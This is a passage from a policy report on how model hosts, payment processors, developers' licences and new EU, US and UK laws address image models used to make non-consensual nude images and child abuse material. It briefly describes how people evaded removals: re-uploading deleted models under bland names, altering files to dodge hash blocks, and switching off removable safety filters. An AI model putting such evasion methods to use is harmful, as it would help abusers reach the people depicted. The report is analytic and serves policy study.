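Hugging Face could use a language model to find Spaces without filters, as Bouchaud and Semenzin did, then require a filter in the most popular image editors and switch off those that still lacked one. A single filter for all Spaces would be hard to build, because each Space is a separate program that can take its input in any form, and some pass the work to another company's server. Some developers would evade the check, but it would cover the demos that most people use.

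A host that runs models can also enforce a developer's terms. In July 2025 Stability AI changed its acceptable use policy to forbid sexually explicit images. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site would remove Stability AI's core models from its generator on 30 July, the day before the new policy took effect. Civitai complied without a lawsuit because it was a known business with something to lose. People who already had the weights on their own computers could keep using them as before.

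### What the rules forbid and what stays online

Hugging Face forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors, but it does not list pornography as such among its banned material. Civitai also allows adult content, but since May 2025 it has banned all models and images of real people. Its *Policy Update* (2025) applies the ban "regardless of context or rating", so it covers formal portraits as well as nudes. It also covers fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character has Harrison Ford's face.

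Civitai's rule is easier to apply than Hugging Face's because a moderator only has to decide whether a model imitates a real person. Hugging Face's moderators also have to decide whether the model is for sexual use and whether the person agreed, and the file may not show either.

It is unclear whether Hugging Face prohibits non-sexual models of real people. 404 Media found no explicit ban in its policy in July 2025. But the August 2023 version reproduced by Gorwa and Veale prohibits any content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented", and lists this separately from sexual content. The Oxford researchers who counted celebrity models quoted the same wording in 2025. A moderator could read it as covering every unauthorised LoRA of a real person, or only published pictures.

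Other files are much less ambiguous. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a July 2025 investigation by the AI news site Transformer, describes a model made to produce sexual images in which an actress looked like a teenager. It had been on Hugging Face for almost five months. Dozens of other models had explicit file names, and many were for use with BigLust, a pornographic image generator.

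The reporters sent Hugging Face links to everything they had reviewed. The company removed some of the models and left others, including a video model whose description referred to a film released when the actress was 15. It also left open the accounts of the few users who had uploaded most of the material. A spokeswoman said staff were always working to identify content that broke the rules, and asked people to report any they found.

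A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that the site still hosted similar tools. One user had uploaded more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. The model of the teenage-looking actress was gone, but most of the accounts from the first investigation still seemed to exist, with some or all of their files removed.

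These investigations can't show how often Hugging Face enforces its rules, because reporters find only what is still online and miss the models that staff have already deleted. They do show that some such models stayed online despite explicit file names and a public news report. Bouchaud and Semenzin also found posts on Hugging Face that a moderator could recognise without testing a model. These posts compared undressing services on price and on how well each preserved a person's face.

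Civitai's record is uneven too, since users went on posting paid requests for real people after it had banned them.

### Senator Hassan's questions

Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive on 30 July 2026, two days after Bouchaud and Semenzin published their findings. In the letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), she asked what review a Space goes through before it becomes public and how people can report a tool used to make fake nudes of them. She also asked how many tools Hugging Face had identified as capable of making NCII, and how many it had removed or acted against. With those two numbers, outsiders could begin to judge the company's enforcement, which they can't do from news reports.

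Hassan noted that Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. She asked for a timetable and asked which specific technical limits had prevented the company from filtering prompts or scanning outputs.

She requested answers by 20 August. Hugging Face does not appear to have published any, though it may have replied privately. Her letter is a request for information, with no mention of a penalty for ignoring it. In France, the high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the same findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

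Hugging Face's enforcement still looked selective in the autumn. It removed a language model marketed for cyberattacks but left similar ones up, and it did not explain the difference to Stokel-Walker (2026), who reported this in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

### How payment companies changed Civitai

Civitai sells memberships and a virtual currency called Buzz, which users spend to generate images. To collect that money, it needs a payment processor, a firm that handles card payments for other businesses.

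The pressure on Civitai built up over several months. Earlier in 2025, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the site banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis, guns pointed at people and several fetishes. It also stopped users earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find.

404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that Civitai lost its card processor in May despite these changes and announced that it would pause card payments from the 23rd. Users could then no longer buy Buzz or start a membership by card.

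Civitai announced its ban on content depicting real people on 22 May. It said the change was required for continuing talks with "specialist payment partners" and had to be finished that week. It also mentioned new laws, including one that President Trump had signed a few days earlier. The payment companies set the deadline, though the laws may have made a ban likely at some point. Civitai seems not to have wanted the rule, since it said in the same post that it had "spoken at length about the value of likeness content".

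Most public information about the payment companies' demands comes from Civitai. The contracts are private, so we can't tell whether the companies asked for a ban on Indiana Jones fan art or Civitai chose a broad rule because it would be simple to enforce.

Two months later, Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that payment processors were again the reason. A payment company can affect a whole market because rival sites need the same service, whereas a developer's licence covers only that developer's models.

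### Where the removed models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files before deleting them. Users had already begun organising on the chat service Discord to save copies. They wrote software that moved models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches, and by July 2025 their Discord group had hundreds of members.

404 Media's reporter found copies of more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, about a tenth of the total. Wagner and Cetinic, who had collected data from Civitai for their study, supplied a list of the deleted models, which numbered at least 50,000. The share that survived is probably higher, because members were still uploading and others may have kept copies on their own computers. The archivists may also have saved the most popular models first, in which case the copies found could account for much more than a tenth of the downloads.

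The copies on Hugging Face had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching for a celebrity's name. The group built a separate website where visitors could enter a model's old name or address and get its description, sample pictures and links to the copies.

Visitors could also search by SHA-256 hash, a 64-character code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names, and Wagner and Cetinic's list included the hash of each deleted model. Hugging Face could use such a list to block exact copies as people upload them. Uploaders could get round the block by changing a single number in a file, which would change the hash but make no visible difference to the pictures the model produces. Still, the check takes little effort and would have caught files that the archivists uploaded unchanged.

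### What does removal achieve?

A host can remove a tool from its site but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and popular tools tend to reappear. In 2019 GitHub disabled copies of DeepNude, a program that put a naked body on a photograph of a clothed woman. Gorwa and Veale found several imitations on the site in autumn 2023.

Removing a model from a hosting site makes it harder to find and use. Before May 2025, a teenager who wanted fake pictures of a singer could search for her name on Civitai. Afterwards, he had to know that an archive of the removed models existed, download a file with a meaningless name and load it into his own software. Those steps may stop an impulsive user, but they are a small obstacle for a committed one. The effect also depends on other hosts. If Hugging Face had blocked the re-uploads, the archivists would have had to pay for storage or find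 a less convenient service.

The effect on new models may be larger. People who make LoRAs of celebrities want an audience and sometimes payment, and a ban removes both on that site. Kamachee and colleagues call developers and hosts "critical bottlenecks" because they are few compared with the people who modify or use models. One decision by Civitai affected thousands of uploaders, while a developer enforcing its licence would have had to pursue each one separately.

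However, people can still train a LoRA at home or use an image editor that doesn't need one. Deleting a LoRA of an actress doesn't protect a woman whose colleague uploads her picture to a general editing model. To protect her, a host would have to act against the editor, which many people use to remove backgrounds or restore old pictures. Filtering requests to a hosted demo would deal with part of this problem and disrupt those users much less than deleting the model would.

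The early judgements of Civitai's ban were forecasts, made before it was known how users would respond. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of NCII, "at least temporarily". In a note dated 27 May 2025, Hawkins and colleagues expected the site to remove all 35,000 models they had studied.

The later reports count files, so we can't use them to work out whether people made fewer abusive pictures. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face in May 2026 for words such as "undress", "teen" and "realistic" and found more than 29,000 models. They acknowledge that these words don't prove what a model is for. Without the same search from before the ban, we also can't tell whether the number rose or fell.

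A better test would track how many requests for fake nudes appeared on a fixed set of forums, and how many were fulfilled, for several months before and after a removal. It would also have to cover the sites people moved to. Otherwise a drop on Civitai could look like success when the same activity had moved to Discord.

### Objections to leaving it to hosts

A broad rule removes a lot of harmless work. Civitai's ban applies to a self-portrait, a model of a consenting performer and a caricature of a head of state. Two of the deleted models that reappeared on Hugging Face imitated Vladimir Putin, and people might well want those for satire. Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent, which could allow some models back. Verification would help the performer, but satirists don't usually get permission from their subjects.

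The themes that Civitai banned under payment pressure are harder to defend as protection for anyone. For example, a crime novel's cover could easily show a gun pointed at a detective. Payment companies have imposed similar restrictions elsewhere. 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* reports that Fansly, a site where people sell mostly adult pictures and videos, blamed processors for a ban on some animal-like characters, which the processors classed as simulated bestiality.

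Payment companies also apply their rules unevenly. The processor Stripe had a policy excluding adult services, and it cut off WishTender, a gift service used by dominatrixes. At the time, Stripe was still handling payments for Civitai, as 404 Media noted in *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes*. Users were making millions of pornographic images on Civitai and another site that Stripe served. An artist who loses income through such a decision has no contract with the processor and may have nobody to appeal to.

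Hosts can also enforce licence terms that a court might reject. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice. Staff cited a ban on political and religious uses in the licence of an underlying voice project. The company later said the rights holder had asked for the removal, but Gorwa and Veale couldn't establish whether official pressure was behind the request. GitHub had received a similar request from China in 2021, based on Chinese law, and apparently left many of the projects concerned available in Europe. Hugging Face's policy allows it to act on breaches of any "applicable License", so its staff may have to interpret whatever terms an uploader or developer has written, including a ban on political uses.

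Researchers can also lose material they need. In 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed code that demonstrated a flaw in Microsoft's email software. Security researchers objected that publishing such code after a fix is normal practice. GitHub eventually adopted a narrower rule aimed at attackers who use its servers to deliver malware. People who build detectors for fake images similarly need the models that make them. Deleting a model's page also destroys evidence of who used the model and how often. 404 Media could trace the re-uploads only because Wagner and Cetinic had collected their data before the ban.

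A host could answer part of this objection by moving a disputed model behind a gate and approving a few research groups by hand. It could also publish each removal with its reason and offer an appeal. GitHub has partly done this. In 2020 it took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a complaint from the US recording industry. It restored the program after a public outcry and legal advice, and set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest similar complaints. Someone who posts anonymously may still not want to appeal, because a formal counter-notice under US copyright law must identify the sender.

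These objections are strongest against payment companies, which privately set rules for whole categories of lawful work. They are much weaker against removing a LoRA that combines a real woman's name with a pornographic generator. Hugging Face's written policy already forbids such models, and the links reporters sent it in 2025 gave it a chance to apply the policy without banning anything else.

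## What do laws now demand of those who release or host image models?

Until recently, Hugging Face and Civitai could largely decide how strictly to police tools for making fake nudes. Several governments have now passed laws on the subject. Some apply to model developers, some to hosts, and others to people who make or publish abusive images. A developer's licence or filter may therefore be important under one law and irrelevant under another.

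### The EU ban on systems that make NCII or CSAM

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned a short list of practices since February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, endorsed it on 29 June, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). The new bans took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

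One ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or alter CSAM. Both bans prohibit supplying such systems in the EU and using them.

Read broadly, this would outlaw most image generators, because most can produce a nude in some circumstances. The regulation therefore limits what it forbids the provider to do. A provider is whoever develops a system and supplies it under their own name, even free of charge. The provider breaks the law if the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. A provider of a general-purpose system breaks it only if two things are true:

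- the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification"; and
- the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that reliably prevent the material and correct misuse that people observe or report.

The final text requires reasonable measures, but they don't have to be permanent. After the provisional deal in May, Euronews (2026) had reported that developers would have to build permanent safety blocks into their core software.

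A deployer, the Act's term for someone who uses a system, breaks the law only by using it for the purpose of making the prohibited material. An illustrator may draw book covers with a model that has no safeguards, and commits no offence if it produces a nude by accident. The definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use. A man who makes fake nudes of a colleague at home therefore seems to fall outside this ban, though national criminal law may apply to him. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making such images and then publishing them.

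The NCII ban applies only if the person is depicted realistically, but the scene can be impossible, as in a convincing nude of a minister on the Moon. The ban does not cover cartoons of real people, images of invented people, or edits that expose nothing more, such as brightening an existing nude. The CSAM ban has exceptions for police work and for legitimate testing of whether a system complies.

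### Would a licence term or a removable filter be enough?

The regulation's introductory notes, which guide courts but create no duties, list safeguards that a provider could use. These include cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering outputs and imposing "usage restrictions". A safety checker and a licence that forbids NCII could therefore both count in a developer's favour.

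Neither is likely to be enough alone. According to the notes, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the prohibited material. Nobody has shown that licence terms have this effect.

The provider must take account of foreseeable ways to get round its safeguards without significant technical modification. A removable filter such as Stable Diffusion's safety checker fits this test poorly, because anyone can turn it off with a small change to the program that is hard to call significant. Safeguards in the weights fit the test better because users can't simply delete them.

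It is less clear how the test treats retraining. Someone who collects pictures and trains a LoRA on them for an evening has arguably made a significant modification, but someone else can then download that LoRA and load it in a minute, with the same effect on the model. The developer has a good defence in both cases if courts look at the size of the change, but a much weaker one in the second case if they look at the effort an ordinary user needs.

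The table applies the regulation's wording to four imaginary products. These are predictions, because no court has interpreted the ban.

| Product | Value of a licence term | Value of a filter | What would matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| App sold for undressing people in photographs | None without consent | None without consent | A reliable way to collect and prove consent |
| Open-weight model that obeys plain requests to undress someone | Little | Little, if users can remove it easily | Safeguards in the weights |
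| Open-weight model with cleaned data and safety training | Some | Some | Tests of how easily users can undo the training |
| Website that runs a model for its users | More, because the operator can close accounts | High, because users can't remove it | Quick correction after reports of misuse |

An open-weight developer might also argue that it released a model, not an "AI system". The AI Act treats a model as a component that needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. This argument would be stronger for a file of weights alone than for a download that includes code that turns prompts into pictures. The European Union text mentions "open-source releases" in discussing how providers should correct misuse, so its drafters evidently expected the ban to cover some of them.

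For such releases, the corrective measures must be reasonable given how the developer distributed the system. A developer could publish a safer version and take down the old one. Authorities can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a system, but a recall would not remove copies from people's computers.

The Commission has not finished its guidance on these points. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on banned practices don't cover the new bans. Developers therefore have to comply before they know how the Commission will interpret "significant technical modification".

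The law firm Paul, Weiss advises providers of image, video and audio generators to prioritise filtering training data and using classifiers on inputs and outputs. This advice is better suited to companies that run their own service than to developers that only publish weights.

### Hosts, fines and the first days of the ban

The new bans don't mention hosts. Hugging Face is the provider of systems it develops itself, but it would be hard to argue that it is the provider of every model that others upload. A different law, the Digital Services Act, requires hosts to let people report illegal content. A host that learns of such content and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability.

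Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, argue that this arrangement is too weak because it sets no fixed deadline for removal, depends on victims to find the images, and reserves its strictest duties for the largest platforms. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. This broad category includes eight members, all women, for whom live manipulated images existed, and 22 for whom the search found "gateway" pages, which placed a link to an undressing tool beside the politician's biography or portrait.

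A gateway page generates nothing, so the ban may not apply to its owner. Shultz and colleagues want the EU rules to cover these sites and the misuse of open-weight models, and to impose duties of care on hosts, app stores and payment companies. The regulation partly covers open-weight models through its test for general-purpose systems, but the older law still governs hosts.

Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore pay up to €70 million, and a small or medium-sized firm with a turnover of €10 million up to €700,000. Read literally, the formula would cap the fine for a start-up with no revenue at zero. Many makers of undressing tools are small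 or anonymous, so an order to shut a service down may matter more than a fine.

Nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December, one day after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). This shows only that these sites didn't close in anticipation of the ban.

### How a restriction can cost a developer its open-source exemption

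The AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences from some of its requirements, but the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the exemption does not cover banned practices. A developer who releases a model under Apache 2.0 is therefore still subject to the ban on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

A second exemption covers general-purpose AI models. EUbusiness reports that the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 put a model in this class if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Some image generators will fall below that threshold. CompVis reported about 150,000 hours of processor time for the first version of Stable Diffusion, on chips with a top speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the chips averaged a third of that speed, training took about 5.6 × 10²² operations, just over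 half the threshold.

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model normally has to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. The developer is exempt from both duties if the licence lets people access, use, change and redistribute the model, and if the weights and information about the architecture and use are public. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption.

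Publishing the weights is not enough, because the licence must also qualify. Under the guidelines, disqualifying terms include a limit to non-commercial or research use, a ban on redistribution, a threshold based on the number of users, and a requirement to buy a separate licence for certain commercial uses. Black Forest Labs' non-commercial licence would fail, while the Apache licence on its smaller klein model should pass. Stability AI's free licence probably fails too, because it requires companies with revenue over $1 million to pay.

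It is harder to say whether OpenRAIL licences qualify for the exemption. The guidelines appear to allow narrow, proportionate restrictions on uses that seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights. A ban on NCII fits that description well, but the Stable Diffusion licence also has much broader restrictions, forbidding all medical interpretation and disparaging other people. A developer who wants both the exemption and some use restrictions would do better to prohibit a short list of serious harms than to adopt all eleven of CompVis's clauses.

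The exemption gives developers a reason to drop restrictions, though probably a weak one, because losing it means more paperwork, not a ban on release. Enforcement has also been gentle. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail.

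### California's duty to revoke a licence

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942, passed in 2024) covers the labelling of AI content, whether or not the content is abusive. It applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than 1 million monthly visitors or users. The system must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio it makes, identifying the developer, the system and its version, and the time. The developer must also offer a free tool for detecting the mark. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed these duties from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

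The Act makes developers enforce it through their licences. A developer that licenses its system must require the licensee by contract to keep the system able to add the mark. If the developer learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The developer risks a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Government lawyers can ask a court to stop a licensee who keeps using the system.

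A licence term is compulsory, but it doesn't replace the mark. A removable watermark, such as the one in FLUX.2's example code, is risky because anyone who leaves it out will produce the unmarked pictures that the Act is meant to prevent.

Revoking a licence doesn't affect copies already downloaded, but the Act then requires the user, as a licensee, to stop using the model. This duty applies whether or not copyright protects the weights. Uncertainty over that protection is the main weakness in developers' own claims against users. The state could enforce the duty against a company that strips the marks from a commercial service.

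It is much less useful against a private user. The 96 hours start only when the developer finds out, which is unlikely when the use is private. Someone who took the files from a mirror may not be a licensee at all. The Act also doesn't specify whether a public download counts as licensing a system to each person who takes it, or how a developer should count users it never sees.

The Act is hard to reconcile with the usual open licences. Apache 2.0 and the Stable Diffusion licence both grant copyright permission irrevocably. A developer above the user threshold that publishes under either would be promising not to withdraw permission that California may order it to withdraw. The developer could instead write a licence that requires users to keep the mark and lets the developer revoke permission. But a model released under such a licence might not qualify for the EU exemption, which depends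 on freedom to modify the model.

AB 853 also adds a rule for hosts from 1 January 2027. A site that offers model weights or source code for download by Californians must not knowingly make available a generative AI system that doesn't add the required marks. Hugging Face could comply by removing a model or asking its developer to fix it. The word "knowingly" may protect a host that has never tested a particular model.

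The EU requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable format. Jarovsky notes that the grace period for systems already on the market before August 2026 ended on 2 December. The rule also applies to open-source systems, but it does not require anyone to revoke a licence.

### The UK offence for tools that make CSAM

The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 bans making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an image generator designed for CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence covers things "made or adapted" for creating such images, including computer files as well as finished programs.

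This definition probably doesn't cover a general model such as Stable Diffusion, since its developers didn't make it for that purpose. It does cover a LoRA that somebody trained to produce CSAM, even if that person never generates a picture. An OpenRAIL licence or a bundled safety checker would not make the LoRA lawful.

The offence covers possession, so it applies to people who download such a tool and run it at home. Police still have to find the file, but unlike Black Forest Labs, they can search a computer. The UK government has also provided for authorised testers to check whether models can produce CSAM, because a developer could otherwise commit a crime by testing its own safeguards.

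### The Take It Down Act and Minnesota's law

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, is mainly about publication. Under the Act, it is a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic AI fake. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish such an image can also be a crime.

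Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. The UK has introduced the same deadline, according to Shultz and colleagues.

The Act covers images but not the models that make them. If someone posts a LoRA of an actress with a nude sample image, she can demand the removal of the image. The Act gives her no clear right to have the LoRA removed, even though it makes such images easier to produce. Nor does the Act require developers to filter training data or attach a licence. A host that receives a valid request must take the image down, whatever terms of service the uploader agreed to.

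Minnesota has gone further and targeted the tools. Lieff Cabraser's *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis Discussing xAI Grok Child Safety* (2026) describes a new state law banning "nudify" apps that let users create explicit deepfakes. A version that legislators debated in 2025 would have applied to the owners of websites, apps and software, with civil penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Under a rule like that, a clause in the terms of service would do little to protect an operator whose tool still undressed people, and a filter would help only if it worked.

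Objections to such a law rest on two federal rules. The Constitution protects most speech, including some offensive images, so a state has to define the forbidden pictures narrowly. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, prevents states from holding a website liable as the publisher of what its users supply. That would be a weak defence for the maker of an undressing app, whose own software produces the picture, but a better one for a host that only stores another person's model.

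### The class action against SpaceXAI and Stability AI

None of these laws lets a victim sue Stability AI just for publishing a model that somebody misused. A case in California tests whether older laws do. In March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, now called SpaceXAI, over CSAM that someone made from real photographs of them. Two more plaintiffs joined in July, and the amended complaint added Stability AI as a defendant. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

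The claims against Stability AI concern the first three plaintiffs. Their complaint alleges that the app on the perpetrator's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools", according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). The plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, alleges that Stability AI trained early models on a dataset known to contain CSAM. The firm says Stability AI then released a version with stronger restrictions, found that fewer people wanted it, and removed those restrictions from the next release to win users back.

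Stability AI rejects any suggestion that safety isn't a top priority. It told reporters that it has "implemented robust safeguards" and works with civil society groups and other technology companies to strengthen them. SpaceXAI did not respond to the reporters' questions.

The backlash against version 2.0 and its low use fit the plaintiffs' account, but motive is harder to prove. In December 2022 Stability AI loosened the training-data filter for version 2.1, saying that the earlier filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people. If the complaint refers to that release, a court would have to decide whether the company was correcting a technical mistake or giving up a safeguard for profit.

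Researchers reported CSAM in the LAION collection in December 2023, more than a year after the first Stable Diffusion release. The plaintiffs would therefore need earlier evidence to show that Stability AI knew about the material when it trained those models. They might instead argue that the company should have checked the dataset, or that it kept distributing the models after the discovery.

The plaintiffs must also connect the company to the images. The perpetrator used an app made by someone other than Stability AI, and the app's maker may have changed the model. According to Lieff Cabraser (2026), the March complaint, which was against xAI alone, alleged that people also misused xAI's technology through apps that licensed it. The court may therefore have to establish which company's model each app used and, if it was Stability AI's, which version.

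The allegations about the two newer plaintiffs show that the evidence can be very different when a company runs the model itself. One plaintiff's stepfather allegedly used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from a photograph taken when she was about 11. The complaint alleges that SpaceXAI sent only one report about her to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, left out the abusive images, and didn't give investigators the stepfather's IP address. US law requires online services to report CSAM they know about. A developer that only publishes weights usually has nothing to report and no user IP addresses to give investigators.

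### Do terms and a filter amount to reasonable care?

The plaintiffs are suing under Masha's Law, which lets victims of certain federal child-exploitation crimes claim either their actual losses or a fixed $150,000. They also accuse the companies of negligence, defective product design, creating a public nuisance and benefiting from sex trafficking. They want money and a court order for better safeguards, on behalf of everyone in the United States whose childhood photographs have been misused in this way through Grok or apps built on Stability AI's models.

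The negligence and design claims bear most closely on whether a developer who publishes weights with a licence and a filter has done enough. No court appears to have ruled on that. In what seems to be a separate suit by women over Grok deepfakes, a federal judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. That decision was procedural, and Grok is a closed service.

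Stability AI could cite its licence, which forbids exploiting minors, as evidence that it took precautions. The plaintiffs could cite the same clause as evidence that the company foresaw the misuse. The licence can't waive the teenagers' claims, since they never agreed to it. Stability AI could also cite the safety checker as an effort to block sexual images, but the plaintiffs could point out that the company knew users could switch it off.

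Stability AI's best defence may be that other people chose to commit serious crimes with modified software. Courts often release a manufacturer from liability when someone later alters its product, but less readily when the alteration was easy to predict. The plaintiffs will argue that Stability AI had already released a safer design. A ruling for them on this point would push developers to build safeguards into the weights, because a removable filter would be weak evidence of care.

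A new EU directive on product liability may give European victims another way to seek compensation. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for medically recognised psychological harm from a defective product without proving negligence, and a company can't exclude this liability in a contract. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist's LoRA would normally be exempt, but a company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid API might not be.
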